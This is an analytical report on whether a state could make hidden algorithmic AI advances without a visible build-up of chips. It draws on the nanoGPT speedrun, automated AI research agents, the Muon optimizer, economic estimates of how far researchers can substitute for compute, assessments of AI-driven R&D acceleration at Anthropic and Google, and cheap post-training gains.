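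The contest's rules partly explain this finding. Entrants have to improve a small model, so they have no reason to submit a method that helps only in a large one. The contest can therefore show that small teams find useful scale-independent methods, but not how many scale-dependent ones they overlook.

A state with few chips would need almost ten years of such methods, at a gain of 1.6-fold a year, to make up for a hundredfold disadvantage in compute, even if the leading state made no further gains. A small state could overtake a large one this way only with a jump like Brunborg's that also worked for general abilities, or with a long series of smaller gains that its rivals failed to find.

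### What the failures cost

In July 2026, METR published interviews with two contestants who held 25 of the 82 records up to April. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all of their records. They mostly experimented on a single chip and moved to a full server for the final tests. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and both said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. One found a new form of attention after trying about 30 ideas over a Christmas break.

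These interviews help answer the objection that published results don't show the compute used in failed attempts. One contestant spent about $3,000 on 18 records. At $3.44 an hour, the price Gundlach gives for renting an H100 in 2024, that buys about 870 hours, or 48 hours per record. A two-minute training run on 8 chips uses about 16 minutes of chip time, so each record took well over 100 times as much compute as one run. But the contestant's whole year of research, including failures, used only about 10^21 FLOP, less than it took to train GPT-2.

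Contestants need little compute partly because the task lets them test an idea in minutes. Someone improving a model that takes a week to train would need far more compute to test as many ideas. METR's estimate of the effort also leaves out the research behind methods that contestants borrowed from elsewhere.

### Automated contestants

If ideas are the bottleneck, AI systems that propose and test ideas could make small clusters much more productive. They would not necessarily also speed up research inside the large laboratories. The speedrun has become a common test of these systems, partly because their results can be compared with human ones.

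In METR's July study, six AI models started from the 86-second record, each with access to 32 H100s and a limit of $10,000 and five days per run. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shortened training by about 1.5 percent and 1 percent. Two older models made no improvement that held up when checked again. METR estimates that human contestants need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent, so the best model was cheaper than a person up to a budget of about $3,300. That threshold would be $120 if humans needed $1,000 for each 1 percent, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

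The agents used compute inefficiently. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost, so the compute for a $10,000 run cost more than either of the human contestants had spent on all their records. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, most of them small changes to settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best agents' changes acceptable, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

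Another group of experiments used a version of the contest that fixes the model and data and counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes the first of these experiments. Over two weeks in spring, two AI agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours on H200s, a slightly newer Nvidia chip. That is equivalent to running about 42 chips continuously. The agents reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. They relied heavily on methods that people were publishing at the same time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

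By August, the agents needed less help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on 8 H200s and without internet access. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82 percent of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. Fable 5's best run lasted almost nine days and included about 800 experiments, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

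Nearly all the models found similar ideas. The better models ran more careful experiments, retesting doubtful results and returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the method had changed. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful techniques resembled published ones. The models may have learned some of these techniques from training data. METR discarded separate runs because models recalled specific records from later in the contest.

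These agents would be most useful to a laboratory that is behind. METR's breakdown of the speedrun suggests that most of the available gain came from applying known methods well, and Fable 5 can evidently do much of that without supervision. It is less clear that the agents would give a state a secret lead, because that requires something its rivals don't know. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the test's design or from the models. Progress between spring and August was fast enough that this limit may not last.

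The hardware for such a programme would be hard to notice. A hundred copies of Fable 5's run would use 800 chips and draw about a megawatt, although running the AI models would take additional compute, perhaps in another company's data centers. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would work in real training runs. A state that ran a hundred copies might therefore have many promising methods and no way of knowing which to use.

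### Muon and the cost of proof

One method from the speedrun has made the whole journey to large models. Muon, an optimizer, first appeared in the contest's third record. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts every parameter according to that parameter's own history. Muon treats each matrix of parameters as a unit. An update to a matrix combines many directions of change, and a few strong directions tend to dominate. To even them out, Muon repeatedly replaces the strength s of each direction with

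3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A direction that starts with strength 0.1 has strength 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, and further steps keep it between about 0.7 and 1.2. So weak directions contribute almost as much to the update as strong ones.

Anyone with a server could see within an hour that Muon helped a small model, but showing that it helped a large one took a company's resources. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made two changes to scale Muon up. They added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, and adjusted the size of the updates for different parameters. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. At the usual 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, this run took about 10^23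 FLOP, roughly 12,000 times as much as the first entry in the speedrun.

Success at that size did not settle whether Muon would work at the frontier. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) could only estimate Muon's effect on a training run like that of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Muon would in theory add 0.5 percent to the computation, but the existing software repeated some of the work on many chips, and nobody had yet demonstrated a version that avoided this. At that scale, Muon might therefore have needed fewer steps but saved less time than expected.

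METR notes that Moonshot later used Muon in Kimi K2 and that another Chinese developer used it in GLM-4.5. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. This implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, 30 times as much as in the earlier test.

Researchers were still testing Muon on other designs in 2026, when *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reported results from two mixture-of-experts models at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, except that AdamW worked better for one type of layer. Muon's results also kept improving as batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates) increased, while AdamW's did not. Large batches let more chips work in parallel, so this advantage matters most to developers with large clusters. It may also explain why METR says Muon complements scale. Gundlach saw no clear scale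 dependence in the contest, but a contest with 8 chips would be unlikely to reveal this kind of benefit.

Muon's history suggests that finding an idea can take much less compute than confirming that it works. In the contest, Muon was one of many methods that improved a small model, and the results did not show which of them would transfer to larger models. A developer about to commit a large cluster to one training run for months has good reason to want proof first.

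How much compute that proof takes depends on how a laboratory chooses what to test. Suppose it has 100 ideas that look good at 10^19 FLOP. Testing every one at 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s almost ten months. Testing all of them at 10^20 FLOP, then the best ten at 10^22 and the best one at 10^23, would take about six days on the same chips. This staged procedure would miss strongly scale-dependent methods that look unimpressive at 10^20 FLOP, so heavy experiment compute matters most for those methods.

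A laboratory can also try an unproven method in its next full model without testing it separately first. The laboratory loses an expensive run if the method fails, but outsiders have no separate period of testing to observe.

Secrecy increases the compute a developer needs to confirm that an advance works at scale. Muon was public from the start, so its inventors did not have to run the large tests themselves, and every laboratory could learn from Moonshot's results. A state that had found Muon and kept it secret would have had to test it alone. A run the size of Moonshot's first test takes 1,000 H100s about three days. It would occupy all the chips of a state with 100 H100s for about a month, but only a small fraction of the chips of a state with tens of thousands for three days.

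## Evidence on how much research depends on experiment compute

How much compute a laboratory needs to confirm an idea such as Muon depends partly on its researchers. Good researchers may choose better experiments, run fewer of them, or learn as much from a small model as others learn from a large one. Economists who study AI development therefore ask whether more or better researchers can make up for limited compute. If they can, a state with many talented researchers and few chips could make major discoveries without outsiders noticing. Otherwise, the discovery premise is much stronger than the catalogue of inventions that needed little compute suggests.

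### Trading researchers for compute

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula for research is

research output = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is research compute, L is research labor and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the result. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

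The table shows how many times larger output becomes when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Research labor | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double output, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, whereas at σ = 2, adding researchers could increase output without limit.

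Suppose a rival has a hundredth of the leading state's compute and wants to match that state's research output. At σ = 2, the rival needs 3.6 times as many researchers as the leader, which a large country might well have. At σ = 1, it needs 100 times as many. At σ = 0.5, it cannot exceed 2 percent of the leader's output, however many researchers it hires.

Most work on this question is about whether AI systems could rapidly speed up their own development, since AI could multiply research labor much faster than anyone can build chips. But AI systems that do research also run on chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) counts AI labor as the number of copies that a company's hardware can run. A state that replaced its scarce human researchers with AI systems would need less compute for experiments only if σ were high, and would need compute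 to run the systems either way.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. Such a company uses more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and σ can be estimated from the size of that increase.

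Their baseline model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. Their second model gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The baseline model measures the compute input in FLOP, while the second measures it in near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This difference can greatly change the estimate of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, frontier training runs grow 1,000-fold, and a company gives each researcher 1,000 times as much compute. If we count FLOP, compute per researcher rises 1,000-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 3. If we count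 near-frontier experiments, each one costs 100 times as much as before and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0.

The choice between the models therefore depends on whether researchers have to test methods near frontier scale. Price data can't settle this question, which the earlier sections on scale-dependent methods discuss. Whitfill and Wu allow for small experiments with a factor x. If a company can reliably extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000 and the same compute is enough for 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant x doesn't affect their estimate of σ, but its size could matter more than σ for a state with few chips. If x is 1,000, a developer with 1 percent of the compute for one frontier run could still run ten useful experiments.

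Each model also has its own problems. Adding the size of frontier runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. For the second model, Whitfill and Wu made the crude assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate depends only on how staff numbers changed. They acknowledge that the assumption could be badly wrong.

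The staffing data are rough too, because the headcounts include product and operations employees and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Experiments that could settle it

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have argued that only experiments can settle the question. Past data are a poor guide because successful laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time, and when both inputs grow together, almost any σ fits the data. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, while the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

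Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI systems in place of some of the human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

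We would probably learn little from the survey. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises output 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2, and a manager is unlikely to reliably tell a 33 percent gain from a 46 percent gain. The two values of σ give very different outputs only when labor changes by a factor of ten or more. Few managers have seen a change that large with human staff, though some may soon see one with AI.

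Another indirect approach uses spending. If a company divides its money efficiently, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. Researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If most of the rest pays for compute, a small cut in compute would reduce output more than the same percentage cut in staff. This holds only for small changes, so it doesn't show how a hundredfold shortage of chips would affect a state's research.

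### A forecast in which compute is the only research input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts METR's time horizon, assuming that compute alone limits research. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

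In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, A. Algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where E is experiment compute, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find and λ measures the returns to more experiments. No term represents researchers. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to the growth of compute, and so is growth in the time horizon. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

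Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, whereas the simple trend suggests 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

These delays follow from the assumption, so they are not evidence for it. Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of the model. They checked whether the time horizon rises smoothly with training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that it roughly does. In an appendix they add researchers to the formula, and the forecast stays the same if labor and compute grow at similar rates. Their record of past growth therefore can't show whether compute or researchers caused the progress.

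Recent data also fit the model less well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a 2026 update to the measurements, reports that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate has roughly doubled. Under the model, compute growth should have doubled too, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that it was constant through 2025. The post predicts that the pace will fall again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If that is right, progress sped up partly because developers changed what they used their compute for.

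Even in this model, algorithms keep improving after compute stops growing. Suppose β and λ are both 1, and a laboratory whose algorithms were improving threefold a year freezes its experiment compute. From then on, A rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. After five years its algorithms are about 6.5 times better than at the freeze, whereas continued growth in compute would have made them 243 times better. Progress is much slower, but a 6.5-fold gain would still be important to a rival government, and the laboratory would have made it without buying more chips.

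### Where the laboratories' compute goes

Laboratories divide their chips between experiments, final training runs and serving users. The best public estimate of the split between the first two comes from Josh You of Epoch AI. As Cunningham and colleagues report it, 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, which excludes serving users, went to experiments and 10 percent went to final training runs. They cite similar estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models. The figures for Chinese companies are particularly relevant to the discovery premise because they suggest that developers with fewer chips also use most of their R&D compute for experiments.

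These figures are hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's ratio. Their data put research compute at a third of training compute, while You estimates that experiments use nine times as much compute as final runs. The two sources probably classify compute differently. You's category covers all training that did not directly affect the weights of a released product, so it includes large runs that failed and models that OpenAI kept to itself. A journalist reporting on spending could easily count those as training. The 90 percent is therefore not all research into algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues note that its composition is unclear.

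The figure also doesn't show how much compute OpenAI needed. Researchers with plenty of compute may use more than a discovery requires, as Barnett argues about published methods. If OpenAI lost half its chips, it would drop the least promising experiments first, and its rate of discovery might fall by much less than half.

Laboratories spend so much on experiments partly because results from small models can mislead. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that are good for GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, a much larger model. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team works on this kind of problem. Air Street Press's *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as finding out how to turn compute into smarter models and reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute. But a team that gets better at predicting large runs from small ones reduces the need for large experiments,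 which raises x in Whitfill and Wu's terms. Developers often say that methods fail when scaled up, but they have not published how often this happens.

Laboratories are also dividing their compute differently, because they now use some of it to run AI systems that help with the research. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, or running models that write its own code, had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the size of that share at any company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories measure three things for the public, including how they allocate compute. Such reports would help economists and regulators, but an unwilling foreign laboratory wouldn't publish them.

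### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI systems have greatly increased the research labor available to laboratories, the economists' question is starting to be tested in practice. METR studied one case in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks from August to October, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

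METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the combined capability score that Ho and colleagues developed. Bot Mutiny reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

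News coverage sometimes broadened the finding. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it may not apply to more complex work.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This suggests that Anthropic sped up by adding research labor rather than by training with more compute, which on its face counts against the discovery premise.

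Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Even after weeks inside the company, METR could give only a wide range for how much research had accelerated and a guess at the reason.

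### Training compute or experiment compute?

METR's confident finding is about training compute, but the discovery premise is about experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably grew because AI assistants let researchers think of and code more experiments, so a sensible company gives them more chips to run those experiments.

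Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles research labor and the company doubles R&D compute in response, the pace of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of that improvement and compute for 45 percent. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the total acceleration, so under the same split, AI labor accounts for 44 percent of the total and compute for 36 percent. Without the extra compute, doubling labor would make progress only about 1.46 times as fast. To double the pace at fixed compute, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

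The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on them. A more serious doubt is whether Anthropic could add research compute that quickly. The chips have to come from new purchases or from other uses, such as serving customers. If they were hard to get, AI labor deserves more of the credit. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes serving users and doesn't show how much went to experiments.

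Surveys of researchers don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic, but warn that the numbers are hard to interpret. If research labor grew fourfold, the largest of these gains, while experiment compute stayed fixed, the equal-weights formula would give 1.6 times the output at σ = 0.5 and 2.25 times at σ = 2. METR's confidence interval includes both values, so the acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with compute being either a severe or a mild bottleneck, even before we account for the additional chips.

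METR looked for limits on further acceleration and, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment the same way. This may well be right for Anthropic, but a company whose compute spending quadruples each year can relieve a shortage of experiment compute by buying more, so its experience is weak evidence about a laboratory under export controls. Tadepalli's earlier model of AI progress left the effect of experiment compute to future research.

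### Google DeepMind's different account

Google published an apparently contrary finding a few weeks before METR published its own. In its section on AI research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that Google has begun to automate some components of the work but that humans remain involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. Google credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

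If Google is right, the extra coding labor did little by itself, and an unusually good model came partly from more compute. This is what we would expect if coding labor and compute are complements, but also if code was never the bottleneck, since an assistant that writes code faster doesn't necessarily choose better experiments. Google's explanation also doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for the final training run, and more compute in the final run would raise the score even if researchers had learned nothing new.

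The disagreement with METR may be smaller than it looks. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers together is much closer to steady progress than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone, and Google's word "significant" is compatible with a modest speed-up. The companies may also use AI differently. By the end of November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that Google DeepMind attributed recent gains in Gemini to AI helping to build its successors, and that AI agents controlled part of the compute for developing the next versions. Either the situation changed quickly or the company was describing it differently. Both companies have an interest in the answer because it affects how governments regulate them and how investors value them.

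### Moonshot and the loss of chips

Anthropic and Google both have plenty of compute. Moonshot, which scaled up Muon, may soon be a test of what happens when a capable laboratory loses much of its compute. Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. But since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026).

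Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

This evidence is among the most relevant available because it concerns a strong team in the kind of country that a Western intelligence service would watch. Moonshot has skilled researchers and has already done well with limited hardware, but it still expects that losing chips would slow it down a lot. This suggests that good researchers can't easily replace compute.

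The report is also only a forecast from anonymous sources, and a company that wants access to chips has a reason to stress the harm of losing it. A release requires a final training run and hardware to serve users as well as experiments, so a longer gap between releases does not necessarily mean slower discovery. Calculating σ from the doubling would also require knowing what share of Moonshot's compute is abroad. With Greenblatt's exponents, halving the pace of research at constant staff would take a loss of about 79 percent of R&D compute, compared with 50 percent if research were strictly proportional to compute.

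The expected result is also a delay. A laboratory that releases one major model a year instead of two still makes discoveries, possibly on domestic chips it already has. A foreign government might even find its progress harder to follow, since it would have fewer releases to examine.

### Total compute and new compute

Evidence from inside laboratories supports a moderate version of the discovery premise. Developers in the United States and China spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, and a laboratory threatened with a loss of compute expects to slow down. A small team with a few servers probably could not reproduce a frontier laboratory's whole research programme, even if it could find one method as important as the Transformer.

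Even if research needs a lot of compute, an outside state may see no change, because the laboratory may already have that compute. A state with 30,000 H100s for R&D, about the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of full speed. One percent of that is enough for 38 experiments of 10^23 FLOP, the scale at which Moonshot first tested Muon on a large model. The state could develop and confirm a secret method with compute that it would otherwise have used for less promising ideas.

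A state with 300 H100s would need its entire capacity for a year to run the same 38 experiments. It would have to buy more chips or be much more selective, so the discovery premise is somewhat plausible in this case. Even so, a tenfold expansion would bring it to only 3,000 chips drawing less than 4 megawatts, which is small for a data center. Experiments are therefore most likely to require a noticeable build-up when a state starts with little compute and tries to copy a leading laboratory's full research programme.

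Experiments are also easier to disperse than a final training run. A large run usually needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while separate experiments can each run in a different place. There is a lot of hardware to run them on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to organisations that nobody would watch for frontier research. Licences for overseas data centers may give governments some information about who rents such chips, but not about which experiments the renters run.

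Changes in how a laboratory uses its chips may matter more than changes in how many it has, and they are much harder to see. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. That may have been one of the largest changes in how the company does research, and outsiders learned of it because OpenAI mentioned it when launching a product.

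## Studies of gains made after pretraining

Most of the experiments and trends described so far concern pretraining, which until 2024 used nearly all the compute in a typical training run. Post-training starts from the pretrained model and changes what it can do. Besides reinforcement learning, it includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a small set of good examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems.

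These stages are a problem for the argument because they can be short. Suppose a state pretrains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and foreign analysts notice. Six months later, the state's researchers find a post-training method that uses 10^24 FLOP to make the model as capable as one pretrained with 10^27 FLOP. A cluster that did the pretraining in 100 days could apply the method in one day. A treaty that required states to report runs above 10^25 FLOP would not cover this run, and an agency waiting for a run ten times larger than the last would miss it.

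### Cheap improvements to finished models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) argued for this concern before reasoning models existed. It surveyed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step, and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each.

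The study's estimates come from published results, not new experiments. Each is based on a case in which a small model that used the technique beat a larger model that did not. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the technique therefore helped at least as much as increasing training compute about 20-fold. It brought no significant gain on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator.

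The table gives four of the techniques, none of which makes the model do more computation when it answers.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% |
| Training on programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | More than 22 on a coding test | 0.04% |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | More than 67 on hard maths, about 5 on science tests | 10% |
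| InstructGPT, which trains a model on human examples and ratings | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% |

Most of the gains in the survey were above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training typically took less than 1 percent of the original compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI later put the usual range for a single technique at 5 to 30.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any one of these numbers. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does well, and InstructGPT's 3,900 comes from human ratings of the behaviour it was trained to produce. When more pretraining hardly helps on a test, even a modest improvement can look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. In other cases, the larger model was a weak basis for comparison. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning was about 9 on several tests, but it relied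 on a Google model that was trained on too little text for its size, and newer models gave smaller gains.

The gains are also often narrow. Learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, while ten times as much pretraining improves almost everything it does. A single technique is therefore a poor substitute for a larger model, but narrow gains may still matter to a government that fears one particular ability, such as designing a weapon.

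Davidson and colleagues concluded that a system for tracking large quantities of chips could identify the training of frontier models but not later improvements, which many more people could afford to make.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. By this estimate, GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions.

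Similar comparisons on two maths tests, and between two Anthropic models, gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than the ordinary ones. If these estimates are right, one change in post-training was worth about as much as the Transformer on these tests and needed little extra training compute.

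Part of the gain came from reasoning models computing for longer before they answer. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to this and half to training, which would put the effect of training alone at roughly threefold. Their split depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. Companies rarely say which model they built a reasoning model from, and if Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had better data, some of the gain attributed to reasoning came from the data. The gain varied by task. About a tenth of the tests they examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

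If reasoning training was a large advance, overall progress should have sped up when it arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. On three measures, a pair of straight lines described progress best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

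The cause of the measured speed-up has to be inferred, because heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. Progress on Epoch AI's combined capability score rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year around April 2024, five months before o1 came out, although that date comes from a fitted trend and is imprecise. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

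The acceleration did not come from much larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they often did not produce the best models.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show this most clearly. Up to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 instead took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model it replaced, and was still better at many useful tasks.

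Epoch explains the choice with illustrative costs. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, roughly the usual ratio of 100 to 1. With the new reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain to the same performance. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training, where tripling the compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less.

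Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each experiment costs more, and the company had too little suitable training data. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, which put pressure on OpenAI to release something soon.

GPT-5 shows that a more capable model need not come from a larger training run, but it is consistent with the idea that progress needs a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. An observer who tracked only final training runs would have seen OpenAI's effort shrink, and would have had to track all of its chips to see that the effort grew.

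Epoch expected the decline in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. At that point, tripling post-training compute would double total training compute, so further gains from post-training would again require much larger runs. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

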